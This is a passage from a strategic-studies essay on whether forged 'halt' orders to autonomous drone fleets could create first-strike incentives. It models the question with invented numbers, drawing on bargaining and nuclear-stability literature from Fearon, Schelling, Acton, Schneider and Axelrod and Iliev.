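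In principle, Blue can reverse a forged halt by ordering its undamaged drones back into the air. Acton similarly argues that a cyber "kill switch" that permanently shut down a nuclear command system seems fanciful, because a state with enough time could find analog or even non-electronic ways to send its orders. He thinks an attacker could hope for a "pause button" at most. Blue would have fewer fallbacks than a nuclear state, because couriers can't direct 1,000 drones in flight.

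Red may also need only a pause. Drones that come down in the sea are lost, and those on open ground are easy to bomb. Once the drones have landed, Red could jam Blue's radios to block the order to resume. Blue could program its drones to carry on when they lose contact, which would protect them from jamming at the start but not from a forged halt order that got through.

### Suppressing a signal and fabricating one

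According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon's current directive lists jamming and spoofing separately among the possible causes of a weapon's failure. Jamming blocks a real signal, while spoofing creates a fake one. Patell and Guest (2026) compare the difficulty of the two in a footnote to *Demonstrating Restraint*.

Their paper is about how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of its more speculative proposals is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Another is automatic degradation, under which important American assets would lock or break down if there were credible evidence of an American first strike. An enemy would have to hide its own attack to keep a shield locked, and fake an American attack to trigger the degradation. Patell and Guest suggest that hiding a signal often amounts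 to jamming, which may be easier than fabricating a valid, authenticated message.

This is because a jammer doesn't need to know anything about the message. It only needs enough power in the right place to garble the order, since a garbled order is as useless as one that never arrives. But a forger has to produce exactly what the receiver checks for. In a well-designed system, every order carries an authentication code, a string of digits calculated from the order and a secret key. If the code is 128 bits long, a random guess has one chance in 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, of being right. Red therefore needs a stolen key, a flaw in the software or an accomplice at Blue's headquarters, and any of these may take years to obtain.

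Patell and Guest make an exception for systems that respond to physical sensors such as radars and seismometers, where causing a false alarm may be easier than concealing an attack perfectly. To hide a missile salvo, an attacker has to fool every sensor that might detect it for as long as it is in view, whereas faking one may take only a few convincing echoes.

Most halt channels would depend on messages, so a forged halt would usually be the harder kind of deception. Designers would lose that advantage if they built drones that Red could halt without Blue's key. For example, Red could use jamming alone to halt a drone that lands whenever it loses contact. If a drone is programmed to land when its sensors place it outside its permitted area, Red could feed it a false position, as may have happened to the RQ-170 that Iran captured.

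### One attack or a thousand

As the earlier example of Red's 40 missiles showed, an all-or-nothing attack can do the same average damage as many separate attacks but have a far better chance of complete success. With a larger force, the result also depends on how many survivors the victim needs. Suppose Red attacks each of Blue's 1,000 drones separately, and each attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of success. On average, 100 drones survive. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is about 9.5. Suppose instead that Red sends a single forged halt with a 90 per cent chance of stopping every drone and a 10 per cent chance of stopping none. The average is again 100 survivors, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

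| | 1,000 independent attacks | One forged halt |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of survivors | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | about 9.5 | 300 |
| Chance that fewer than 50 survive | less than 1 in 100 million | 90% |
| Chance that fewer than 150 survive | more than 99.999% | 90% |

If Blue needs 50 drones to retaliate, the separate attacks will almost certainly fail to disarm it, while the forged halt will succeed nine times in ten. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one fault or attack disables many weapons at once because they share a component, key or network.

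The last row of the table gives the opposite result. If Blue needs 150 drones to retaliate, Red does better with the separate attacks, which are almost certain to succeed, than with a forged halt that fails one time in ten. Common-mode attacks are therefore most dangerous to a force that relies on a small fraction of its weapons surviving. Second-strike forces often do, because a few surviving weapons can deter an attack if each can do enough damage.

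The calculation also depends heavily on its assumptions. If Red could raise the success rate of each separate attack from 90 to about 96 per cent, it would have roughly the same 90 per cent chance of leaving fewer than 50 drones. Real air raids are not fully independent, because bad weather or a wrong map can spoil many attacks at once.

A more important assumption is that the forged halt reaches every drone. If 6 per cent of Blue's drones are out of radio range, switched off or running older software that rejects the order, 60 survive even a perfect forgery, which is enough to retaliate. Blue could get a similar benefit by deliberately dividing its force into separately controlled groups. But Red could then bomb the remaining drones and, at the same 90 per cent success rate, leave about six of the 60. A forged halt therefore looks most useful as the opening move of a larger attack, much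 as disabling operations accompanied bombing in the recent wars.

### Networks with few centres

Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the shape of a network affects whether cyber operations against it make nuclear war more likely. A network consists of nodes, such as command posts, radars and weapons, and the links between them. A network with many small nodes and many routes between them can lose many nodes and still work, but one that runs everything through a few large hubs may fail if it loses one or two. States still build centralized networks because they are faster, cheaper and easier to control. A nuclear state also has reason to limit the number of places that can order a launch, because this makes it harder for a rogue officer to start a war.

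Schneider distinguishes three ways nuclear weapons might come into use. In *deliberate* escalation, leaders choose to use them as part of their strategy, for instance to win by going first. In *inadvertent* escalation, a conventional war has consequences that its planners didn't intend, such as the victim mistaking a strike for an attack on its nuclear forces. In *accidental* use, nobody in authority decides to fire. Which of these is most likely depends on the number of hubs and on *entanglement*, the sharing of networks, sensors or platforms between nuclear and conventional forces.

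| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional parts entangled | Inadvertent use most likely | Accidental use most likely |
| Nuclear and conventional parts separate | Deliberate use most likely | Most resistant to cyberattack, but slowest and most expensive |

Deliberate use is most likely in the lower left because an attacker there can be most confident. It knows that losing one hub would cripple the network and, because the networks are separate, that the hub is a nuclear one. Schneider makes a similar argument about the weapons themselves. A state with lasting access to a flaw in a component that many enemy weapons share might risk a first strike because it would expect no reply. The common-mode calculation shows why such a flaw would be more useful to an attacker than a good way to disable one weapon at a time.

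The table sets out hypotheses that Schneider derives from network theory and applies to the parts of a nuclear arsenal. Nobody has tested them against crises in which leaders faced different networks, since no record of such crises exists. The reasoning about confidence is still persuasive, and a halt channel seems to belong in the lower left of the table too, because a few authorised senders issue an order that must reach every weapon, and the weapons do little except carry it out.

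However, network theory mostly deals with attacks that remove nodes, while a forged halt works only if the network stays up. This difference particularly affects the lower-right box. Extra nodes and routes protect well against bombs and jamming because genuine orders can get around a broken link, but the extra routes also help a forged order spread. A drone fleet whose members pass messages to one another could be very hard to jam and very easy to halt, unless each drone checks the order itself with a key that the others don't share.

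Schneider thinks the most likely danger is corrupted data that leads operators to distrust everything they see, rather than a disabled hub or a broken weapon. Something similar could happen with a halt channel. After one forged halt order, Blue's officers might set the remaining drones to ignore all stop orders, which could leave Blue's government unable to enforce a ceasefire a week later.

### Shared networks

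Acton has developed the argument about entanglement in most detail, and a Carnegie Endowment summary of his research (2018) gives examples. Russian ground-based radars that warn of nuclear attack can also track objects in space, which may help Russia attack American satellites. China's air-defence radars help protect both its nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy fighting a purely conventional war would have good military reasons to disable either kind of radar.

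*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls these "incidental attacks" because the attacker wants to weaken the victim's conventional operations and damages its nuclear command system along the way. Acton gives four reasons to think the risk is growing. Conventional and cyber weapons have become better at reaching command systems. The United States and probably its rivals rely more on dual-use equipment, which serves both conventional and nuclear operations. Cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with fewer backups. Finally, all three countries' war plans now include attacks on dual-use equipment.

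Such an attack could create pressure to "use it or lose it", but even a government confident in its nuclear forces may misread the attack. Acton writes that if the United States thought Russia was disrupting the US early-warning system, it might conclude that Moscow was trying to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear attack. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) had already argued that the threat extends to satellites and equipment far from the fighting, so a government can't avoid the problem just by keeping its command posts away from the front.

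In cyber operations, spying is hard to tell from preparation for an attack. Malware may also spread further than its makers intended, or the victim may blame the wrong country. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, Acton recounts, but the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

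Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject this argument. They consider "use it or lose it" false logic, and they note that states have often used dual-capable systems in war without setting off an inadvertent nuclear escalation. They also think such systems may strengthen deterrence. Their historical point is a good reason not to treat every shared system as a trigger for nuclear war. But Acton is worried about blinding a nuclear rival's early-warning satellites, which is a much harder test than flying a dual-capable bomber against a country without nuclear weapons.

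A halt channel raises the problem of entanglement if, for example, Blue sends stop orders to its drones through the same satellites that carry orders to its nuclear submarines. Red may only want to make the drones land, but Blue's engineers would find an intruder in a network that also serves the submarines, and they might have less than an hour to work out what the intruder intended. Separate satellites would reduce that danger, but by Schneider's reasoning Red would then know exactly which network it was attacking.

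### From nuclear networks to drones

Schneider and Acton write about nuclear command systems, so applying their arguments to automated conventional forces is an inference. Some differences make the danger smaller. Blue can lose all its drones and still have an army, and perhaps nuclear weapons, so it has less reason to panic than a government about to lose its only deterrent. It can also replace drones much faster than missile submarines.

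Other differences make the risk of a first strike larger. Drones are built by the thousand with identical parts and software, so a single flaw is more likely to disable many of them at once. And a leader who would never start a nuclear war for a few hours' advantage might start a conventional one. In Schneider's table, "deliberate" means deciding to use nuclear weapons, whereas Red's cabinet would be deciding whether to force some drones to land and bomb an airfield. Nobody knows how these differences balance out.

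The main objection is that an attacker may never get into the central nodes. Schneider accepts this, describing nuclear command nodes as both the hardest cyber targets and the most dangerous vulnerabilities. An intruder would need physical access to cables on the enemy's soil, or would have to intercept encrypted radio or satellite links from within line of sight. Russian experts disagree about whether their own country's system is vulnerable. Acton quotes three, including a former general in the missile forces, who wrote that it was isolated and probably not vulnerable to cyberattack, and another influential Russian scholar who feared that cyber weapons could paralyse it completely.

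The objection is serious for the common-mode calculation, which uses an assumed 90 per cent chance that the forged halt would work. If the chance were 20 per cent, few cabinets would start a war on those odds. If halt channels were as well protected as the best nuclear command systems, premise 1 would probably be false most of the time.

Halt channels are unlikely to be as well protected as the networks behind nuclear operations, at least at first. Acton judges that those networks are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere, and few armed forces will spend as much to protect a drone that costs less than a car. A halt channel also has to reach weapons in the field by radio, so Blue can't protect all of it with cables buried under its own territory, and Red may capture drones and study them.

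Even if Blue protects its halt channel well, its ministers may not be reassured, because they cannot prove that Red has failed to gain access.

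## When the power to disable rewards striking first

In a crisis, doubt about the halt channel may push Blue's ministers towards war even if Red has found no way into it. A state might attack first because it can disable the enemy and expects an easier victory if it does so before the enemy is ready. It might also attack first out of fear, because it expects the enemy to disable it and would rather fight while its own weapons still work. A government that can't forge a halt order lacks the first motive, but it can still fear being disabled.

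### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling gives the classic account of this fear in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). He imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

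In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper, Schelling (1958) had already examined how a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side takes account of the other's fears. In the island case, Red's government may not want to fight. But its defence minister may guess that Blue no longer trusts its drones, and may therefore expect Blue to attack while they still fly. If Blue foresees this reasoning, it has another reason to attack soon, and the chance of war grows although neither side has done anything new.

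Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their predicament. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon doubts it, citing a 1989 article in which Robert Powell argued that rational adversaries would not get caught in such a spiral. Fearon writes that if each side wants to attack only to forestall the other, the two have a coordination problem, and he finds it farfetched that two governments couldn't solve it by talking.

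This objection is right that if neither government would gain by attacking a peaceful rival, and both know it, neither has reason to fear an attack. But talking may be harder than Fearon suggests when the subject is a forged halt, because Blue and Red would have to reassure each other about a capability that neither will admit to having.

### How large an advantage peace can survive

Fearon argues that because war destroys lives and money, two governments that could foresee its outcome should both prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it would have won. One reason they may fight anyway is that neither can trust the other to keep the deal. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can credibly promise to keep it. Repeated dealings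 don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate later.

Fearon then works out how large the advantage of striking first must be to prevent any bargain from holding. Suppose the island is worth 1 and the winner of a war takes all of it. Blue's chance of winning is *p*<sub>f</sub> if Blue strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if Red strikes first. War costs Blue *c*<sub>B</sub> and Red *c*<sub>R</sub>, both measured as shares of the island's value. A peace deal gives Blue a share *x* and Red the rest.

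1. Blue has no reason to attack if its share is at least what it expects to get by attacking, so *x* ≥ *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>.
2. Red wins with probability 1 − *p*<sub>s</sub> if it attacks first. It has no reason to attack if 1 − *x* ≥ 1 − *p*<sub>s</sub> − *c*<sub>R</sub>, which is the same as *x* ≤ *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>R</sub>.
3. A share that satisfies both governments exists only if *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>R</sub>, or, after rearranging, *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>B</sub> + *c*<sub>R</sub>.

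A peaceful bargain can therefore hold only if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises Blue's chance of winning by no more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

Going first helps Red by the same amount, raising its chance of winning from 1 − *p*<sub>f</sub> to 1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>. Each side therefore has as much to fear from the other going first as the other has to gain by it. If Red finds a way to win by going first, Blue's chance of winning after a Red attack falls, and Blue has that much more to gain by striking first, even if it has acquired no new weapon.

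Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side has a 0.55 chance of winning if it strikes first and 0.45 if it strikes second, and that each would suffer losses worth 0.15 in a war. The gap is 0.10, well below the limit of 0.30, so a wide range of peaceful deals is possible. Any deal that gives Blue between 40 and 60 per cent of the island leaves both governments better off than attacking.

### Adding a forged halt

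Now suppose each side can open its attack with a forged halt that works with probability *q*<sub>1</sub>. If the halt works, the striker's chance of winning rises to 0.95, because it can bomb the other side's drones while they are grounded. If the halt fails, the chance stays at 0.55. The striker therefore wins with probability 0.55 + 0.40*q*<sub>1</sub>, and the side that waited wins with probability 0.45 − 0.40*q*<sub>1</sub>. The gap becomes 0.10 + 0.80*q*<sub>1</sub>.

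This reaches the limit of 0.30 when *q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.25. Above that value, no division of the island can hold. For example, if the halt works four times in ten, either side can expect 0.71 − 0.15 = 0.56 by attacking, and the island cannot be divided so that both sides get 56 per cent.

In this example, a forged halt that works only one time in four is therefore enough to rule out every peaceful bargain. The result depends on the losses from war being fairly small. If each side's losses equaled half the island's value, the limit would be 1, and the gap would stay below it even with a perfect halt.

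Even below the limit, a forged halt reduces how strongly a government must suspect an attack before striking first looks better than waiting. Suppose Blue and Red have split the island evenly and Blue must decide tonight whether to attack. If Blue waits and Red stays peaceful, Blue keeps its 0.50. If Blue waits and Red attacks, Blue gets its chance of winning when struck first, less the cost of war. The last column of the table gives the probability of a Red attack above which Blue does better by attacking.

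| Chance that an opening halt works | Blue's expected result if it attacks first | Blue's expected result if Red attacks first | Suspicion above which Blue should attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.26 | 25% |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.22 | about 7% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0% |

Without a forged halt, Blue should start a war only if it thinks war is more likely than not. If a forged halt works one time in five, a 7 per cent suspicion is enough to justify striking first, even though both governments would still prefer to keep the even split. Red is in the same position, so it should strike first if it believes there is more than a 7 per cent chance that Blue's suspicion has passed 7 per cent.

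Schelling's multiplier looks much more dangerous in the third row than in the first. Two perfectly informed governments might still not attack, as Powell's argument implies, but real governments would not know the first-column figure for their rival's halt, and perhaps not for their own. A minister could easily raise an estimate from 5 per cent to 10 after seeing a few odd log entries.

### If the victim can answer in kind

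So far, the side struck first could not send a forged halt of its own. Suppose now that if the opening halt fails, the victim can try to halt the attacker's drones, and succeeds with probability *q*<sub>2</sub>. If the victim succeeds, the attacker's chance of winning drops to 0.05.

If an opening halt works 40 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.42 when the victim can't answer, 0.30 when its answer works 20 per cent of the time, and 0.18 when it works 40 per cent of the time. Only the last is comfortably within the limit of 0.30. Each ten-point rise in *q*<sub>2</sub> reduces the gap by 0.06 rather than 0.10, because the victim gets its turn only in the 60 per cent of cases where the opening halt fails.

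Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He suggests that if rivals have penetrated each other's military systems about equally, the result could be "a mild force for peace". A general who doesn't know whether his own systems will work has less confidence in any complicated operation, including a surprise attack.

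The invented case only partly supports this idea. When both halts work 40 per cent of the time, the gap of 0.18 is much smaller than it would be if the victim could not respond, but still larger than the 0.10 that applied when nobody could forge anything. Equal skill doesn't cancel the advantage of going first if a successful opening halt takes away the victim's turn.

Fearon's suggestion works better if the victim can still forge a halt after its own drones have landed. It may well be able to, since it could send the order with a stolen key and a transmitter far from any drone. Suppose each side gets one attempt whatever the other does, and each has an even chance of winning the war if both fleets are grounded. If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success, the gap falls to about 0.04, and peace is slightly safer than it was before either side learned to forge a halt.

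### A shift in power or a reason to hurry

A vulnerability can help one side win without giving either side a reason to strike first. The table compares five cases, again with invented numbers. Every halt has a 40 per cent chance of working, and "at any time" means a side can use its halt whether or not it has been attacked or halted.

| Who can forge a halt | Red's chance of winning if Red strikes first | Red's chance if Blue strikes first | Gap | Red's share in deals that can hold |
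|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 40–60% |
| Only Red, at any time | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 56–80% |
| Only Red, as an opening move | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 56–60% |
| Both, as an opening move | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.42 | none |
| Both, at any time | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 37–63% |

When Red alone can halt Blue's drones at any time, Red becomes much stronger, but the gap between striking first and striking second shrinks. Red can wait because it can still halt the drones if Blue attacks, which also means Blue gains little by attacking. The vulnerability mostly shifts power from Blue to Red. Both sides would still prefer many possible deals to war, but all of those deals give Red more than half the island.

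If Red's halt works only as an opening move, Red's chance of winning when it strikes first is still 0.71, but the range of deals that can hold shrinks to between 56 and 60 per cent. Blue can't forge anything in this case, but it is as strongly tempted to attack as Red is, because its chance of winning is 0.55 if it strikes first and only 0.29 if Red does.

The danger comes from how much more a side gains by using the vulnerability now than by using it after the other side has moved. A halt that works best in the first minutes of a war gives both sides a reason to strike first, whereas one that each side can still use equally well once war has begun mostly affects who wins, or cancels out.

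Halt channels are probably most useful to an attacker in the first minutes of a war. Using a forged order may reveal the flaw to the victim, who can then change keys or switch the channel off. Bombs may also destroy the people and equipment the victim would need to respond. A forged order needs a working link to the weapons, and that link may not last long. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, expects major rivals of the United States to target its command links early in a conflict.

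A pure shift in power can still do harm. In the second row of the table, an even split of the island can no longer hold, because Red expects 56 per cent from attacking. Blue would be better off conceding something, but it doesn't know this because Red has to keep its advantage secret.

Fearon finds the same difficulty in the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, and knew how much their own army had improved. Boasting wouldn't have persuaded the Russians, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

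That war happened because one side didn't know something, and in principle better information could have prevented it. Better information doesn't solve the problem when striking first brings a large advantage, because Blue and Red could know everything about each other's forces and each would still want to attack first.

A shift in power can also cause a preventive war if the side that will become weaker sees it coming. Suppose Red and Blue split the island evenly, and Blue learns that next year Red will be able to halt Blue's drones at any time. If Blue strikes first now, it can expect 5.5 years' worth of the island over the next ten years, minus war costs of 1.5, which leaves 4. If Blue waits, Red can offer it at most the whole island for the one year before the shift. After that, Red can demand 80 per cent, which leaves Blue with a fifth of the island for nine years, or 1.8. Waiting is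 worth at most 2.8, so Blue prefers to fight.

Red might sincerely promise to be reasonable next year, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger. This problem is central to Fearon's account of preventive war. Powell (2006) connects preventive war with first-strike advantages, arguing that in both cases large and rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down. A successful forged halt would be an extreme example, since the shift would take minutes.

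### How much weight the model can bear

Fearon doesn't think that governments are often past the limit. Preemptive wars are rare. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but even then he does not find them reasoning that one side would want to attack however they settled the diplomatic issues. They had all been living at peace with the same military technology. They also began to worry about striking first quite late in the crisis, and had to weigh that worry against the political harm of looking like the aggressor.

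He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage worsens other causes of war by leaving fewer deals that can hold. If an opening halt works one time in five, the island deals that can hold range only from 48 to 52 per cent. A dispute over a harbour that neither side will share, or a small misjudgement of the other's resolve, could then end the talks.

His evidence from 1914 is only partly reassuring about forged halts. Governments had known about railways and mobilisation timetables for decades, so they had had time to adjust to them. A newly discovered flaw could take a forged halt at the start of a war from useless to 40 per cent reliable in a week, and perhaps only one side would know.

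The model also leaves out how a halt might change the cost of a war. Fearon notes that an advantage for the attacker can mean lower costs rather than better odds. Lower costs alone can't eliminate every deal, but they leave fewer of them. Suppose forged halts didn't change the odds but spared each attacker enough casualties to cut its costs from 0.15 to 0.05. The limit would drop to 0.10, equal to the gap that existed before anyone could forge an order.

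Fearon's third possibility, by contrast, is that some weapons may make war less attractive to a state that cares most about its survival, because they make both total victory and total defeat more likely and a stalemate less likely. The forged halt is a gamble of this kind, because Red either grounds most of Blue's fleet or faces all of it, fully alert. The model assumes that a coin toss for the whole island is as good as half the island for certain. Many cabinets would prefer the certain half, so they would want better odds than the model implies they need.

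### Surviving nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that a forged halt would tempt one great power to attack another. Suppose an attack over the island carries a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange that would do each side damage equal to 20 times the island's value. That adds 0.20 to each side's expected losses from war and raises the limit from 0.30 to 0.70. An opening halt would then need a three-in-four chance of working, rather than one in four, for every bargain to fail.

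Schelling's remedy for the fear of surprise attack was a force able to survive one. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he argued that such a force would put its owner in a good position to combat the dangers of preemption and false alarms. A government that is sure it can retaliate can wait to find out whether an alarm is real.

In 2025 several authors debated whether advanced AI could remove this safeguard. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that it probably would not, and explained their reasoning that November on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They see three ways to stop a rival from retaliating: destroy all its weapons, stop the missiles it fires, or disable the networks that carry the order to fire. Disabling the networks is the closest to a forged halt, and Winter-Levy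 thinks AI would most plausibly make a difference there through cyber operations.

But, like Acton, he expects that disabling a network would mostly give the attacker time, during which it would still have to find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model built from whatever it knew about a highly secret system.

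Retaliation might follow even if the network went down. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order them to fire. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar purpose. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says that by most accounts it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and got no answer from the General Staff, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

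Fearon's 2025 chapter reaches much the same conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual work. He writes that the attacker would have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the command system recovered, and that thousands of steps would have to go right the first time. He guesses that a leader is unlikely to plan such an attack in cold blood, and thinks the greater risk lies in "reciprocal fears" during an intense crisis or at the start of a war.

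Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on how much success an attacker would need. The first, dominant among academics, holds that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is close to pointless, since the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. The second, which has long shaped American policy, sees an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A government that takes the second view could find a partly successful halt worth having.

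In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues instead that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike feasible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this could happen temporarily if one side's AI improves faster than the other side can adapt its forces. The vulnerable side might not notice, because satellites can't detect that a rival has become better at analyzing data it already collects.

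The problem of testing seems to be the sceptics' best argument, because it would still apply after much progress in AI. A president can doubt even an extremely capable system's estimate of success. The argument is weaker for drones than for nuclear forces, because Red can practise on drones it has captured, and a failed attack would lose it a battle rather than its cities.

The potential victim's confidence also matters. Jim Mitre and his fellow editors, introducing the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stress that even if a disarming strike is technically unrealistic, a state could attack because it fears that a rival will soon be capable of one. Horowitz similarly argues that the more confident nuclear states are that they can retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

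Even a secure nuclear arsenal may not protect the island. Fearon compares a contest between nuclear powers to an auction where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. That helps a government defending its capital, but Blue would struggle to make the same threat over a small island and some grounded drones, particularly because Trinkunas and Lin expect attackers to count on a defender hesitating to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. If Red puts the risk of nuclear war at one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the limit is only 0.34, so nuclear weapons barely change the calculation.

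### Allies and short halts

Nuclear weapons affect the costs in Fearon's condition. Allies also reduce the advantage gained from a successful halt. In the example, grounding the victim's drones gives the attacker a 95 per cent chance of winning. If Blue has an ally, Green, whose forces don't take orders through Blue's halt channel, Red's chance after a successful halt might be only 75 per cent. Blue's chance after successfully halting Red's forces would still be 95 per cent, so the gap becomes 0.10 + 0.60*q*<sub>1</sub>. The opening halt would then have to work a third of the time, rather than a quarter, for the gap to reach the original limit of 0.30. If Red had a similar ally too, the halt would have to work half the time.

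This protection would disappear if Green had bought the same drones with the same software, as allies often do because it is cheaper and more convenient. It also depends on Green joining the war. Schelling thought that a small American garrison on an ally's soil was useful largely because its soldiers could die, which would make it very hard for Washington to stay out. Leys points out that a garrison of robots can't serve this purpose. A forged halt makes the problem worse, since it could disable Green's robots without damaging any of them. Leys considers programming such weapons to strike automatically and ignore their commanders once an invasion begins, which would make the commitment more believable but could also start a war by mistake.

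The length of the halt matters at least as much. The 95 per cent figure assumes that the attacker has time to find and destroy the victim's drones on the ground. If either side, once halted, could regain control after a few hours with most of its fleet intact, a successful halt might raise the attacker's chance only from 55 to 65 per cent. The gap would then be 0.10 + 0.20*q*<sub>1</sub>, which just reaches 0.30 when the halt is certain to work, so a short halt alone would never push the two sides past the limit in this example.

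A few hours may nevertheless be enough to take an island. When Blue's drones fly again, they may find Red's troops ashore and its air defences in place, and Blue will have to decide whether to start a fight with much heavier losses to retake the island. Red would then be the defender, and Fearon (2025) expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, since attackers have to expose themselves as they cross open ground.

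## Secret access that may not last

The bargaining example gave a forged halt a fixed chance of working, but Red's way into Blue's halt channel is *perishable access*. It may vanish at any time because Blue patches its software, changes a setting or discovers the intruder. A fixed chance is roughly right for missiles, since Red can store them for years, test a few and parade the rest through its capital without making them less dangerous.

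If Blue replaces its keys during routine maintenance, Red's stolen copy stops working, and Red may find this out only when it sends the stop order and the drones keep flying. Red could log in every week to check, but each login gives Blue another chance to notice the intrusion.

Red could fully test the stop order only by landing Blue's fleet. Practising on captured drones can show that one drone obeys the order, but not that Blue's live network will carry it to thousands of them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon so secret that its users never practise with it in realistic conditions tends to underperform, and may not work at all. Cyber capabilities also need continuous funding and specialist staff, as ALSSA, a US military organisation, points out. Red could therefore spend years maintaining access that Blue has already closed by accident.

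### When to use it

If Red lands Blue's drones over a minor quarrel, Blue will repair the flaw and Red won't have it for a war. If Red saves it for a war, it may be gone by then. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this trade-off into a small mathematical model. The owner of a "resource", meaning any way to exploit a weakness in a particular target's computers, decides in each period whether to use it. Four terms describe the choice:

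- The *stakes* (*s*) are what the owner would gain by using the resource now. The owner knows today's stakes and how often each level comes up, but not when.
- *Persistence* (*P*) is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the owner leaves it unused.
- *Stealth* (*S*) is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the owner uses it now.
- The *threshold* (*T*) is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner will use it.

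Let *u* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in any one period, *G* the average stakes when they do, and *w* a discount factor that makes later gains count for less. The value of the resource, *V*, is then:

*V* = *u*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *u*)*wPV*

The first part covers periods in which the owner uses the resource, and the second covers periods in which the owner waits. Collecting the terms in *V* gives:

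*V* = *uG* / [1 − *wP* + *uw*(*P* − *S*)]

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, a die roll sets the stakes, persistence is 0.1, stealth is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.9. An owner who uses the resource at every opportunity gets 3.5 ÷ 0.955, or about 3.66, which matches their published figure.

By these equations, using the resource today reduces its future value by *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, so the owner should use it when the current stakes exceed that amount. The owner therefore has more reason to wait when persistence is high and to act early when stealth is high.

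Suppose Red's forged halt can work only once, because Blue would overhaul the whole system afterwards, so stealth is zero. Each month the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and Red doesn't discount the future. The table gives the value of the access under each policy Red might follow.

| Red uses its access when the stakes are | Value if monthly persistence is 95% | Value if monthly persistence is 50% |
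|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 4.80 | 1.71 |
| 5 or more | **5.00** | 2.75 |
| 4 or more | 4.76 | 3.33 |
| 3 or more | 4.39 | 3.60 |
| 2 or more | 3.96 | **3.64** |
| anything | 3.50 | 3.50 |

This month the stakes are 4. With 95 per cent persistence, keeping the access is worth 0.95 × 5.00, or 4.75, so Red should wait. With 50 per cent persistence, keeping it is worth 0.50 × 3.64, or 1.82, so Red should use it at once. Blue has done nothing more threatening in the second case than in the first. Red's best choice changes at a persistence of about 89 per cent a month, at which unused access lasts nine months on average.

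Red would be more patient if a war mattered far more than an ordinary dispute. If the six equally likely stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, Red should wait for stakes of 32 when persistence is 95 per cent, and for stakes of at least 8 when it is 50 per cent. A year without an attack is therefore poor evidence that Blue's drones are safe. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low, since an attacker may be saving its best methods.

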